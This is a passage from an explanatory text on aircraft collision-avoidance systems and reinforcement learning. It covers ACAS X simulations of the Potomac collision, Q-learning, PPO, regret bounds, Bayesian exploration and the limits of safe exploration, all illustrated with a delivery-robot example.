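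ACAS X has moved from simulation towards routine use. About a year after the January 2025 collision over the Potomac River in Washington, FlightGlobal reported that US and European regulators had acted to permit ACAS X in commercial airspace. Legislation that would press the FAA to plan for its widespread adoption was still awaiting enactment. Its variants now include Xa for airliners, Xr for helicopters and Xo for operations such as parallel approaches. For unmanned aircraft, AVweb reports that Reliable Robotics has completed flight tests for the FAA around Hollister Municipal Airport in California, using a system built on ACAS X that advises remote pilots. The company says the tests helped to validate how the system's behaviour changes between en route airspace and the area around an airport. The data went to the committees that write the technical standards.

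The FAA simulated the Potomac collision between a CRJ700 regional jet and a military UH-60 helicopter, with a prototype of ACAS Xr on board the helicopter. Neal Suchy, who manages the agency's TCAS programme, presented the results at a National Transportation Safety Board hearing in July 2025. The helicopter's crew would have received a traffic advisory 73 seconds before the accident. A traffic advisory alerts the crew to another aircraft but does not recommend a manoeuvre. Suchy said the prototype significantly reduced the risk of collision in the simulations, without any change to the systems on airliners.

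Newer logic in the airliner would have made little difference. At low altitude, TCAS and ACAS Xa both withhold instructions to climb or descend, and Suchy told the hearing that either would have given the jet's crew only a traffic alert. To get more, he said, "you'd have to lower the inhibits". The designers had ruled out an instruction to climb at that height, so neither a better model of the helicopter's movements nor a larger penalty for collisions could have produced one.

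## Learning a policy from trial and error

The ACAS X table depends on a model that engineers wrote before the first flight. Many tasks have no such model, so a learner has to learn from the results of its own actions.

### Learning from one trip at a time

For each state and action, the learner stores a number, Q(s, a). This is its current estimate of the total cost of taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. (The capital Q has nothing to do with q, the chance of a blocked corridor.) After each action it moves the estimate part of the way towards what it has just observed:

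new estimate = old estimate + α × (observed cost − old estimate)

The *learning rate*, α, is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose the delivery robot starts with an estimate of 10 minutes for the corridor and a learning rate of 0.1. If it finds the corridor blocked on its first trip and takes 20 minutes, the estimate rises to 10 + 0.1 × (20 − 10), or 11 minutes. A clear trip of 4 minutes would instead lower it to 9.4.

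The long route always takes 10 minutes, so its estimate stays at 10, while the corridor's estimate is now 11. A robot that always takes the route with the lower estimate therefore chooses the long route and learns nothing more about the corridor.

Even if the corridor is blocked on only one trip in five, the robot has a 36% chance of giving it up within two trips, because a blockage on either one pushes the estimate above 10. Two clear trips at the start lower the estimate to 8.86, which is low enough that one blockage won't push it above 10. But five blocked trips in a row push it above 10 from any value it can have reached. Such a run is certain to occur over enough trips, so the robot will eventually abandon a good corridor permanently.

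A common remedy is the *ε-greedy* rule. The learner picks a random action a fixed share of the time and otherwise takes the one that looks best. If the robot chooses at random on one trip in ten, it tries the corridor about once every twenty trips, and two clear trips through it bring the estimate from 11 back below 10. There are more principled ways to explore, but Q-learning works with any rule that keeps trying every action in every state.

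### Why the update uses the next state's estimate

Suppose the office moves upstairs. Both routes now end in a lobby, where the robot chooses between a lift, which it expects to take 3 minutes, and a ramp, which it expects to take 5. It estimates 12 minutes for the whole journey by the corridor. It reaches the lobby in 4 minutes and chooses the lift, which happens to be busy and takes 13 minutes instead of 3.

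One way to learn from this trip is to wait for the delivery and use the total time of 17 minutes, as *Monte Carlo* methods do. This would raise the corridor's estimate to 12.5, even though the corridor was clear and did not cause the delay.

*Temporal-difference learning* updates the corridor's estimate as soon as the robot reaches the lobby. It adds the 4 minutes already spent to the best estimate from the lobby, 3 minutes, and moves the corridor's estimate towards the total of 7. The new estimate is 11.5. When the lift arrives upstairs, the robot raises the lift's estimate from 3 to 4. The delay is therefore attributed to the lift, and the robot will include it when it updates each route's estimate the next time it takes that route. The lobby's estimates also draw on trips by the long route, so the robot can judge the corridor partly from trips that didn't use it.

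Q-learning applies this step to every action:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [ C + γ × min over a′ of Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here C is the cost of the step just taken and s′ is the state it led to. If the problem uses rewards instead of costs, "max" replaces "min". In the robot's example γ is 1, because the journey ends. Bellman's equation averages over all possible next states, whereas this update uses only the one that occurred. Likelier next states occur more often, so over many visits each gets the right weight without anyone specifying the probabilities.

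Temporal-difference learning has two drawbacks. First, if the estimate for the lobby is wrong, the error passes to the estimate for the corridor. Gammelli and colleagues describe this as accepting some bias in return for less random variation. Second, new information moves back only one step per visit, so after a discovery at the end of a long route, the estimate for the start is the last to improve.

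Taking the smaller estimate also introduces an error. Suppose the lift and the ramp both take 5 minutes, and each estimate is equally likely to be 4 or 6. The smaller estimate is 4 three times out of four, so the robot's estimate from the lobby averages 4.5 minutes when the trip takes 5. *A Cognitive Framework for Autonomous Agents* (Guidi, Shan and colleagues, 2026) mentions this over-optimism as a weakness of Q-learning in random environments.

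### When the estimates become correct

In a problem with finitely many states and actions, bounded rewards and a discount factor below 1, Q-learning's estimates provably converge to the true optimal values with probability 1 if two conditions hold. The learner must try every action in every state infinitely often. For each state and action, the learning rates used on successive visits must also add up to infinity, while their squares add up to a finite number.

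The learning rates have to add up to infinity so that the estimate can recover from any starting error. Their squares have to add up to a finite number so that the random variation in single results eventually averages out. A rate of 1/n on the nth visit satisfies both requirements and makes the estimate a plain average of the results. A fixed rate of 0.1 fails the second requirement, so with q = 0.2 the corridor's estimate would keep varying around the true 7.2 minutes, with a standard deviation of about 1.5 minutes, even after a million trips.

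*An Elementary Proof that Q-learning Converges Almost Surely* (2021) notes that requiring the learning rates for each state-action pair to sum to infinity already implies infinitely many visits to that pair, since a finite number of visits cannot produce an infinite sum. Random exploration does not always deliver those visits. *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* (2026) describes a learner that returns to its starting point only when an episode ends. If it wanders into a region that it cannot leave and where no episode ends, it stays there forever. For example, a robot that rolls into a yard whose door locks behind it can learn nothing more about the building.

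Engineers often keep the learning rate fixed because learning is faster at first. Zhang and Xie (2024) showed in *Constant Stepsize Q-learning* that the estimates then quickly settle into a stable pattern of fluctuation, but the centre of that pattern generally differs from the true value by an amount roughly proportional to the learning rate. Averaging over many steps removes the fluctuation but not this bias. To reduce the bias, they combine the averages from two learning rates. If one rate is twice the other, its bias is about twice as large, so doubling the average from the smaller rate and subtracting the average from the larger one cancels most of the bias.

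The theorem guarantees correct values only in the limit. It does not bound how long learning takes, so a learner may behave badly for a very long time.

### Replacing the table with a neural network

A table needs one entry for every pair of state and action. There are about 10³⁰ possible black-and-white images of only 10 by 10 pixels, so a robot with a camera will almost never see the same image twice. Deep Q-learning replaces the table with a neural network that takes in the state and returns an estimate for each action. After each step, the training program adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference between its estimate and the target, C + γ × min Q(s′, a′).

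The network can give a sensible estimate for an image it wasn't trained on because it has learned from similar ones. For the same reason, adjusting the estimate for one state changes the estimates for others, including those used to compute the target. The convergence theorem no longer applies because it assumes that each entry changes separately.

Value estimates can grow without limit even in a very small problem. Suppose a program represents the values of two states with a single adjustable number w, giving the first state the value w and the second 2w. The first state always leads to the second, and no rewards ever occur, so the correct value of w is 0. If the learner's data contain only the step from the first state to the second and the discount factor is 0.9, each update moves w towards 0.9 × 2w, or 1.8w. At a learning rate of 0.1, w grows by 8% with each update. Starting from 1, it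 reaches about 2,200 after 100 updates. If a table stored the two values separately, the second state's value would stay fixed and the first state's would approach 0.9 times that value.

Deep Q-learning reduces this danger by computing the targets with a separate copy of the network that is updated only occasionally. This steadies the training, but it does not make the theorem apply. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues wrote in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) that Q-learning with such approximations "fails on many simple problems" and is poorly understood. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) still warns that guarantees for exact tables do not automatically carry over to approximations. Planning has the same difficulty when engineers approximate its table.

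### Adjusting the policy directly

A robot arm's controller must set several motor torques, each anywhere within a range, rather than choose from a short list of actions. Finding the combination with the highest estimated value is therefore a difficult search. *Policy-gradient* methods avoid that search by adjusting the policy directly. The policy's adjustable numbers, usually the weights of a neural network, determine the probability of each action.

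The learner runs the policy, records what it did and what total reward followed, and then makes each action it took more or less likely. Write π(a | s) for the probability of action a in state s, θ for the adjustable numbers, and G for the total reward from that action onwards. Apart from discounting, each action contributes

G × (the gradient of log π(a | s) with respect to θ)

to the change in θ. The gradient gives the direction in which θ has to move to make the action more likely, and G determines how far to move and whether to go forwards or backwards. The transition probabilities do not appear. They affect which results occur, but they do not depend on θ, so they drop out of the derivative. The simplest method of this kind is called REINFORCE.

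The delivery robot shows both why the method works and why it is noisy. Let the robot take the corridor with probability 0.5, and let θ control that probability through the usual S-shaped logistic curve. The gradient is then +0.5 after a corridor trip and −0.5 after a trip by the long route. Rewards are minus the minutes taken, and q is 0.2. A positive push makes the corridor more likely:

| Trip | Chance | Push from the reward alone | Push after subtracting the average |
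|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, clear (−4) | 0.4 | −2.0 | +2.3 |
| Corridor, blocked (−20) | 0.1 | −10.0 | −5.7 |
| Long route (−10) | 0.5 | +5.0 | +0.7 |
| Average | | +0.7 | +0.7 |

When updates use the reward alone, even a trip through a clear corridor makes the policy less likely to choose the corridor, because every reward is negative. Trips by the long route reduce that route's probability more strongly, so the average update is in the right direction, but only over many trips. The updates in the last column are calculated after subtracting the average reward under the present policy, −8.6, from each reward. The average update is still +0.7, but the standard deviation falls from about 4.9 to 2.3. An action's *advantage* is its value minus the average value of the state. In problems with many states, a second network, called the *critic*, learns these average values by temporal differences,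 and the policy is called the *actor*.

### What PPO's clipping does

The gradient is reliable only near the policy that produced the data. After a large change, the robot may reach states that it rarely visited before, about which the old records contain little. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the method that Schulman and colleagues introduced, discourages such changes. Let r be the new probability of a recorded action divided by its old probability, and A its estimated advantage. For each recorded action PPO tries to increase

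the smaller of r × A and clip(r) × A

where clip(r) is r kept within limits, typically 0.8 and 1.2.

If an action has an old probability of 0.5 and an advantage of +2, raising its probability to 0.6 makes r equal to 1.2 and the score 2.4. Raising it further leaves the score at 2.4. If the advantage is −2 instead, the score stops improving once the probability has fallen to 0.4. The score is clipped only when the probability has moved too far in the direction that improves it. If the probability of the action with the negative advantage has risen to 0.75, r is 1.5 and the score is −3, with no clipping, so lowering the probability still raises the score.

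Clipping therefore removes the incentive for a larger change but does not prevent one, because all the actions share the same network and an adjustment for one can push another past the limits. Clipping also does not ensure safety, since an action that stays well within the limits can still drive the robot into a wall.

Limiting how much the policy changes in each update matters a great deal for whether training works. Schulman and colleagues trained simulated robots on seven movement tasks, with three runs of a million steps per task, and scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. The average score was 0.82 with clipping at 0.8 and 1.2, 0.74 with the best version that penalized large changes instead, and −0.39 with no limit. The last average was negative because of one task, a running two-legged figure called the half-cheetah, on which the method without a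 limit did far worse than random movement.

The finished policy may also behave differently in use than it did in training. During training, it explores by choosing actions at random around an average. Engineers often remove this randomness afterwards and use only the average action. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* points out that the two versions are not generally equivalent, so tests have to cover the version that will run.

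### On-policy, off-policy and offline learning

Learning methods also differ in which policy's experience they can use. An *on-policy* method learns about the policy that is currently choosing the actions. PPO, for example, collects a batch of experience, uses it for several rounds of updates and then discards it, because the policy that produced it has changed. An *off-policy* method can learn about one policy while another chooses the actions. Q-learning is off-policy because its update uses the estimated value of the best next action, whichever action the learner actually takes, so it can reuse old records and learn from a person's driving.

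SARSA, an on-policy relative of Q-learning, updates its estimates using the action that the learner actually takes next. If the robot in the lobby is about to try the ramp as an experiment, Q-learning updates the corridor's estimate towards 4 + 3 = 7 minutes, and SARSA towards 4 + 5 = 9. SARSA's estimates thus include the losses from the learner's own experiments. For a short path beside an open stairwell, Q-learning estimates the value as if the robot never made a random move, while SARSA's estimate includes the occasional fall, so the robot learns to take a path further from the edge. That is safer for a robot that will go on exploring, though the short path may be perfectly good once exploration stops.

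*Offline* learning uses a fixed set of records and allows no new trials, which makes it attractive where trials are dangerous. An ordinary Q-learner that underestimates an action's cost will eventually take that action and correct the estimate, but an offline learner cannot. Because it looks for the lowest estimated cost, it also tends to select the actions whose costs it underestimates. Offline methods therefore have to stay close to what the records cover. If all 200 of the building's delivery records came from the long route, no method could estimate the corridor's blockage rate from them.

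### Learning and planning on the same grids

Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues (2026), in *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning*, measured how much slower Q-learning is than planning. A simulated robot starts without a map and moves between neighbouring cells of a grid with obstacles, at the same cost per move, until it reaches a goal. The robot either uses Q-learning or explores until it has tried every move in every cell and then runs Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard shortest-path method that works outwards from the goal and finishes with each cell in turn.

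When every move had its intended result, exploring and then planning was far quicker. On the grid that Georgiev and colleagues chose as representative, it was about 135 times faster than Q-learning with no random moves, even counting the time spent exploring, and used about 23 times fewer actions. Trying each move once completes the map, and the planner then needs no more experience. The Q-learner has to revisit the same cells many times while the value of reaching the goal spreads back cell by cell. On another grid, it first reached the goal after 1,127 actions but had the right value for the starting cell only after 20,000.

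The figure of 135 depends on how long the experiment let Q-learning run, because without random moves it never found the right values for all cells. It had the right value for the starting cell after about half that time. With nine random moves in ten, Q-learning got every cell right but took 250 times as long as Dijkstra's algorithm. Much of the gap is due to Dijkstra's algorithm itself, since exploring and then running ordinary value iteration was only 6 times faster than Q-learning without random moves. On a grid without obstacles, the advantage of Dijkstra's algorithm over that version of Q-learning fell to 38 times in run time and 6 times in actions.

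The count of actions also appears to include computation steps, because the two planners explore in the same way, yet their counts on one grid are 4,015 and 35,078. If it does, the planners save more physical moves than the published ratios indicate.

Georgiev and colleagues then made the moves slightly unreliable, so that one in a thousand went astray. They write that planning methods now converged "about two orders of magnitude more quickly" than reinforcement learning. Their own measurements do not show this. The table gives Q-learning's run time as a multiple of the time for the faster form of value iteration, on two grids whose shortest routes had lengths of 28 and 64:

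| Share of random moves | Shorter route | Longer route | All cells right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.2 | 4.3 | Never |
| 25% | 4.1 | 5.7 | Never |
| 50% | 5.9 | 8.7 | Never |
| 75% | 4.1 | 4.5 | Always |
| 90% | 2.2 | 3.0 | Always |
| 100% | 3.2 | 10.3 | Always |

With the best setting, Q-learning took two to three times as long as value iteration, and the largest gap was about tenfold. Even these figures favour value iteration, which was given a perfect model, while Q-learning had to learn from its own moves. Gaps near a hundredfold appeared only when one move in a hundred went astray, in runs that moved entirely at random and never got all the cells right. The times for those runs also mostly reflect the limit on the experiment's length.

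Q-learning without random moves always found the right value for the starting cell, but its wrong values in distant cells still matter. A robot that slips off its usual route has to choose its next moves using the values where it lands. On the grid with the longer route, the policy learned this way once took 27,731 moves to reach a goal 64 moves away.

### Why convergence failed as randomness grew

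When one move in a hundred did not go as intended, Q-learning no longer found the right values for every cell under any of the settings tried. Running it for 5,000 or 10,000 episodes instead of 3,000 did not help. When every move was random, the average distance from the right values stayed nearly constant.

The learning rates explain most of this. Georgiev and colleagues used fixed rates of up to 0.99, and at 0.99 each new result almost entirely replaces the previous estimate. That is ideal when moves never fail, because the latest result is then accurate, but otherwise each failed move replaces a good estimate with a misleading one.

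A rough calculation suggests why the change was so abrupt. In a grid with 1,000 combinations of cell and move, if one move in a thousand goes astray, there is about a 37% chance that the latest try of every combination went as intended. The learner therefore passes through moments when all its estimates are good, and the experiment stopped a run at such a moment. If one move in a hundred goes astray, the chance falls to about 1 in 23,000, and more episodes don't improve it.

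Lower learning rates gave better results. On the grid with the longer route and no random moves, a rate of 0.99 produced the right value for the starting cell in 1% of runs, and a rate of 0.5 did so in all of them. This agrees with Zhang and Xie's theorem about fixed rates, although it covers only small ones. On two simpler grids, a rate of 0.1 was low enough for all cells when one move in ten went astray. At three in ten, only a shrinking rate worked. Georgiev and colleagues used 1/n^0.7 on the nth visit, which meets both of the convergence theorem's requirements. With half the moves going astray, this rate still worked on one of the two grids. On the other, no exponent they tried worked within the length of the experiment.

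### What model-free learning gives in return

These grids suit planners because they are small, the robot always knows which cell it is in, and a complete map fits easily in memory. A *model-free* method, which learns values or a policy without learning transition probabilities, is most useful where those conditions fail. Engineers don't have to model how a foot slips on gravel, and the policy can take a camera image as input. Schulman and colleagues trained PPO on 49 Atari video games, using the screen image as the network's input.

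However, as Guidi and colleagues note, other methods can also use raw images, by learning a model from pixels and planning with it. The remaining advantage of model-free learning is that it needs no model, but it requires more experience in exchange.

Learning by trial and error can take many actions even without images, as the grid results from 2026 show. On the grid with a shortest route of 28, Q-learning with the best setting needed about 93,000 actions to get every cell right. At one second per move, a real robot would need about 26 hours, whereas exploring and then planning would take at most 67 minutes. On a third grid, Q-learning with entirely random moves needed about 365,000 actions, which would take the robot more than four days, compared with at most 18 minutes for the planner.

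The time a system needs to gather this experience depends on how often it makes a decision. A walking machine that adjusts its motors 50 times a second would complete PPO's million steps per task in under six hours. The delivery robot makes one decision per trip, and trips average 7.2 minutes, so a million decisions would take nearly 14 years. For an aircraft system that learned from near-collisions, no rate of gathering them would be acceptable.

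Few projects carry out this trial and error in the physical world. Schulman and colleagues tested PPO on seven movement tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, so the learner still relied on a model that somebody had written.

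## What exploration costs and when it is worth it

The delivery robot can only find out whether the corridor is worth using by trying it. Taking an action partly to learn from it is called *exploration*, and it often gives a worse immediate result than the familiar alternative. Some researchers prove limits on how much reward a given exploration rule can lose in any environment. Others treat exploration as a planning problem and calculate when the information from an experiment is worth the immediate loss.

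### Measuring the loss

*Regret* is the reward the best policy would have earned over a period, minus the reward the learner earned. Suppose the corridor is blocked on one trip in five, so it takes 7.2 minutes on average. Each trip by the long route, which takes 10 minutes, then adds 2.8 minutes of regret. A trip through the corridor adds none on average, even though some take 20 minutes, because the best policy would have taken the corridor too.

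If the robot settles on the long route, its regret grows in proportion to the number of trips. A good exploration rule makes regret grow more slowly than that, so the average loss per trip shrinks towards zero, although the robot may never stop making mistakes.

The robot's choice of route is a *multi-armed bandit*, a problem in which an agent chooses repeatedly among the same actions and no choice affects what is possible later. The name comes from a gambler facing a row of slot machines. Bandits are the simplest setting for comparing exploration rules.

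### Random, optimistic and sampled exploration

The ε-greedy rule picks a random action a fixed share of the time, so its regret keeps growing. If the robot chooses at random on one trip in ten, it takes the long route on half of those trips. Even after it has learned that the corridor is better, it loses 0.14 minutes per trip on average, or 1,400 minutes over 10,000 trips. Engineers can reduce the random share over time, but the robot may settle on the wrong route if they reduce it too fast.

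Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, call random exploration undirected because it ignores what the learner has already tried. They warn that a real robot exploring this way may repeatedly take unsafe actions. If one action in ten is dangerous, a robot that acts at random on one step in ten, and safely otherwise, has a 63% chance of taking the dangerous action within 100 steps.

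Directed rules concentrate on actions whose value is still uncertain. The upper confidence bound (UCB) rule, which tree search applies to simulated futures, also works for real trials. The learner takes the action with the highest value of

average reward so far + √(2 ln t / n)

where t is the number of choices so far and n is the number of times the learner has tried this action. To apply the rule to the robot, rescale the rewards so that a 4-minute trip earns 1, a 20-minute trip earns 0 and the long route earns 0.625. Suppose the robot tries each route once and finds the corridor blocked. It takes the long route on the next two trips, since 0.625 is well above 0. Meanwhile the long route's bonus shrinks and the corridor's grows, and on the fifth trip the robot tries the corridor again. A robot using UCB never abandons a route permanently, but it returns to a bad one less and less often.

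Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, uses a belief instead of a bonus. Before each trip, the robot draws a random value of q, the chance of a blockage, from its belief and acts as if that value were true. If it starts out believing that all values of q from 0 to 1 are equally likely, the draw has a 37.5% chance of falling below the threshold of 0.375, in which case the robot takes the corridor. If that first trip is clear, the chance of taking the corridor on the next one rises to 61%. If the corridor is blocked, the chance falls to 14%, and a second blockage lowers it to 5%. The robot therefore explores less as it becomes more certain.

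*Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues (2015), gives two standard results for how much reward the better exploration rules lose in bandit problems. This loss is called regret. For a fixed problem, the lowest achievable regret grows with the logarithm of the number of trials, T, so going from a thousand trials to a million only doubles it. Thompson sampling achieves this rate. For the hardest problem of a given length, regret grows with √(KT), where K is the number of actions.

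The two answers are compatible because the hardest problem changes with T. Telling apart two actions whose average rewards differ by g takes roughly 1/g² trials, and each wrong choice loses g on average, so finding the better action loses about 1/g in total. A small difference takes many trials to detect, but a learner that ignores it loses at most g × T. The worst case is when these two losses are equal, which happens when g is about 1/√T, and the loss is then about √T. At that point the difference is just too small for the learner to detect in the time it has.

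### Regret when actions have consequences

In an MDP, an experiment can also leave the learner in a bad state. *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Jaksch, Ortner and Auer, 2010) measures how bad this can be by the *diameter*, D. This is the average number of steps the quickest policy needs to get from one state to another, for the pair of states where that number is largest.

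Their algorithm, UCRL2, extends the optimism of UCB from single actions to whole models. It works in phases:

1. From its records, the learner estimates the average reward and the transition probabilities for every action in every state, with a margin of error that narrows as data accumulate.
2. It considers every MDP that fits within those margins and finds the one in which an agent could earn the most. A version of value iteration does this by choosing the most favourable plausible probabilities as well as the best action.
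3. It follows the best policy for that optimistic MDP until it has doubled its experience of some action in some state. Then it starts a new phase.

A policy planned from an optimistic model is nearly the best available if the model is roughly right. Otherwise, following the policy gives the learner data that will correct the model.

Jaksch and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the regret of UCRL2 after T steps is at most

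34 × D × S × √(A × T × log(T/δ))

where S is the number of states, A is the number of actions and rewards lie between 0 and 1. Apart from the logarithm, four times as many steps give twice the total regret, which halves the average loss per step. Twice as many states, or twice the diameter, double the bound. Twice as many actions raise it by about 40%. They also prove that no algorithm can do much better in general. For any learner, some MDP of the given size causes an expected regret of at least 0.015 × √(DSAT), provided that the problem and the number of steps are large enough.

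The bound is far too loose to predict how well a real learner will do. On an open grid of 100 cells with four moves, where opposite corners are 18 steps apart, the sample-size formula of Jaksch and colleagues requires about 100 trillion steps to guarantee an average loss below 0.1 per step with 95% confidence. At one step per second, that would take more than three million years. Exploring everything and then planning took at most about an hour at that speed in the grid experiments of Georgiev and colleagues. The bounds do show which features of a problem make exploration take longer.

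Later work replaced the diameter with the *span*, the largest difference in total reward that the starting state can make to an agent that acts optimally. The span is never larger than the diameter and is often much smaller. The best possible rate is then √(span × S × A × T), ignoring logarithms. Boone and Zhang (2024), in *Achieving Tractable Minimax Optimal Regret in Average Reward MDPs*, gave the first practical computation that achieves this rate, without needing to know the span in advance. But Zamir, Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs*, point out that the guarantee takes effect only after an enormous number of steps, which they call the burn-in cost. The last column below gives this cost for a problem with ten states, four actions and a span of 5, leaving out constants and logarithms:

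| Algorithm | Burn-in cost | Steps in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Boone and Zhang | span¹⁰ × S⁴⁰ × A²⁰ | about 10⁵⁹ |
| Zamir and colleagues, span unknown | span² × S³ × A | 100,000 |
| Zamir and colleagues, span known | span × S³ × A | 20,000 |

Zamir and colleagues prove that any learner that doesn't know the span must incur extra regret that grows with the square of the span. Their algorithm also has lower regret on easy problems. If every move always has its intended result, the algorithm's regret hardly grows with time, because a learner needs to see each move only once.

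### Exploration as planning over beliefs

Bounds of this kind hold for every MDP in a large class, including ones that are unlikely in practice. A decision-theoretic planner instead starts from a belief about which MDPs are likely. It treats the unknown model as a hidden part of the state, like the tiger's position behind one of two doors in the tiger problem. In both cases, the plan already accounts for the value of the information an action reveals, so no separate exploration rule is necessary.

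Take a robot with a uniform belief about q. The chance it assigns to a blockage on the next trip is then

(blockages seen + 1) ÷ (trips seen + 2)

Before the first trip this is 1/2, so the corridor should take 4 + 16 × 1/2 = 12 minutes on average, while the long route takes 10. A robot that considered only the next trip would take the long route, learn nothing about the corridor, and make the same choice on every later trip.

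If the robot tries the corridor and finds it clear, the chance of a blockage falls to 1/3 and the expected time to 9.33 minutes. If it finds the corridor blocked, the expected time rises to 14.67 minutes. A simple plan is to try the corridor once, then commit to whichever route looks better. The trial takes 2 minutes longer than the long route on average. The corridor is clear on the trial with probability 1/2, in which case the robot saves an average of 0.67 minutes on each later delivery. Across both outcomes, the average saving is therefore 1/3 of a minute per later delivery, so the trial saves time overall when more than six further deliveries remain.

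Full planning over beliefs makes the trial worthwhile sooner, because the robot need not commit. If the first corridor trip is clear and the second is not, it can go back to the long route. This freedom limits its losses in a bad corridor and leaves its gains in a good one intact. Working backwards from the last delivery gives these expected savings, in minutes, compared with always taking the long route:

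| Further deliveries after the trial | Try once, then commit | Keep adapting |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1.0 | −0.3 |
| 4 | −0.7 | +0.4 |
| 5 | −0.3 | +1.2 |
| 6 | 0 | +1.9 |
| 7 | +0.3 | +2.7 |

The adaptive robot should try the corridor if at least four further deliveries remain. In this problem, full planning always explores at least as readily as the simple plan, because it includes the option of committing after one trial.

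The best plan for a given belief can still leave the robot on the worse route. If the robot finds the corridor blocked on its first trip and has seven deliveries left, the best plan is never to try the corridor again. If q is really 0.2, this happens one time in five, and the robot then wastes 2.8 minutes on each of the seven deliveries. UCB would eventually correct this error, but it would also make more trips through corridors that really are bad. The plan allows the occasional error because, averaged over the belief about q, further trials would lose more time than they save.

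### The Gittins index

When several routes are uncertain, the planner has to track its belief about each one, and the number of combinations of beliefs grows exponentially with the number of routes. As Ghavamzadeh and colleagues recount, Gittins proved in 1979 that for bandits with discounted rewards, the agent can avoid this growth by calculating one number for each action separately and taking the action with the highest number.

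This *Gittins index* is the highest ratio of expected discounted reward to expected discounted time that the agent can achieve by trying the action for a while and stopping whenever it likes. It equals the fixed reward per step that would be as attractive as the uncertain action. For the untried corridor, with a uniform belief and a discount factor of 0.9, the index corresponds to a fixed route of about 8.8 minutes. This is shorter than the 10-minute long route, so the robot should try the corridor even though it expects the trip to take 12 minutes. The difference between 12 and 8.8 is the value of being able to learn and then choose. If the first trip is blocked, the index rises to about 12 minutes, and the robot switches to the long route.

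The theorem requires each action to stay exactly as it was while the agent is not taking it. It therefore does not apply if the robot can learn about one corridor by using another, or if an action moves the robot to a different part of the building.

### When beliefs meet states

The general form of the problem is the Bayes-adaptive MDP, which Ghavamzadeh and colleagues attribute to Duff (2002). Each of its states combines the agent's physical state with its belief about the transition probabilities. In the usual version, the belief is a set of counts, one for each combination of state s, action a and possible next state s′. The counts start at values that represent the agent's prior knowledge, and after each step the agent adds 1 to the count for the transition it observed. The probability it assigns to s′ is the count for s′ divided by the sum of the counts for s and a.

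These rules are fully known, even though the world is not, so Bellman's equation applies to the combined states. The difficulty is the number of combined states. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues note that with S physical states, the agent might reach Sᵗ combined states after t steps. With 100 physical states, that is ten billion after five steps. Ignoring the order of events reduces the number, which is why the robot's corridor is easy. After 50 trips, there are only 51 possible counts of blockages. Grover, Basu and Dimitrakakis (2020) say in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning via Deep, Sparse Sampling* that working backwards in larger problems is feasible only for short horizons.

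*Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (Guez, Silver and Dayan, 2012) applies sampled tree search to the combined states. Each simulation follows a single model drawn from the agent's current belief, so the program never has to update the belief during a simulation. It also draws transition probabilities only when the simulation needs them. Both measures save a lot of computation. As the number of simulations grows, the chosen action converges on the best one for the belief.

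On a standard maze, the method of Guez and colleagues earned an average total reward of 965, against 818 for the best earlier method in their comparison and 195 for Q-learning with random exploration. On an easier problem it earned 388, barely ahead of the 386 for a simple bonus for rarely tried actions. Guez and colleagues took the 818 and 195 from earlier work that did not report computing times, so the comparison is not quite even. Their program had up to 1.5 seconds to plan each step in the maze, which would be fast enough for the delivery robot but too slow for a machine that adjusts its motors 50 times a second.

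Grover and colleagues make the tree smaller by branching on short policies instead of single actions. Suppose a planner looks 20 steps ahead and considers four actions with two sampled results each. A basic sampled search needs up to 8²⁰ simulated steps, or about a billion billion. If the planner instead chooses among four policies and follows each for five steps, it branches only four times, and the corresponding factor is 8⁴, or 4,096. The saving depends on the belief changing slowly enough that a policy chosen five steps ago is still reasonable.

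*Meta-reinforcement learning* moves the computation to training. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) describes how a learner practises on many tasks and learns a policy whose actions depend on everything it has observed in the present one. A robot trained in thousands of simulated buildings, each with its own q, could learn to test a corridor once or twice and then decide. The training tasks serve as the prior belief, which nobody has to write down. The survey gives the example of a robot cook that has trained in many kitchens and has to find the pots in a new one. This training takes much more data than learning a single task, and the resulting policy may work poorly on tasks unlike the training ones.

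### When the prior is wrong

Evidence quickly changes a uniform belief, but a confident belief may keep the robot from collecting any evidence. Suppose the engineers give the robot a belief as strong as if it had seen 80 blockages in 100 trips. It expects the corridor to take 16.8 minutes, and one clear trip would lower that only to about 16.7. With a few hundred deliveries to go, trying the corridor doesn't look worthwhile, so the robot takes the long route every time. If q is really 0.2, it loses 2.8 minutes per trip on average and never sees evidence against its belief.

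Thompson sampling is less sensitive to a poor prior because it sometimes acts on unlikely models. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues report Liu and Li's analysis of the case with two actions and two possible models. Regret is at most of order √(T/p) when the prior probability p of the true model is small, and √((1 − p)T) when p is large. Ignoring constants, the bound is a hundred times as high when p is 1% as when it is 99%. If the prior gives the true model zero probability, no evidence can raise that probability.

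A Bayesian planner's policy is optimal in the sense that it has the highest expected reward over worlds drawn from the prior. It may still do badly in the particular world where the robot operates.

### Why no learner is safe everywhere

The worst result of trying the corridor is a 20-minute trip. Other experiments can permanently disable the robot. If it drives down a stairwell, it can't use what it learns on later deliveries.

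The argument that exploration cannot be safe in general is that some actions have permanent bad consequences, and a learner with no prior knowledge cannot tell which ones until it has tried them. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a problem called "Heaven or Hell", in which one of two actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever.

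Suppose Heaven gives a reward of 1 per step and Hell gives 0, and two worlds differ only in which door leads to which. The learner has the same information in both worlds before its first choice, so it opens the left-hand door with the same probability, p, in each. It therefore enters Hell with probability p in one world and 1 − p in the other. These probabilities add up to 1, so at least one is 1/2 or more. In that world the learner loses at least half a point per step on average, forever, however well it could have used later evidence.

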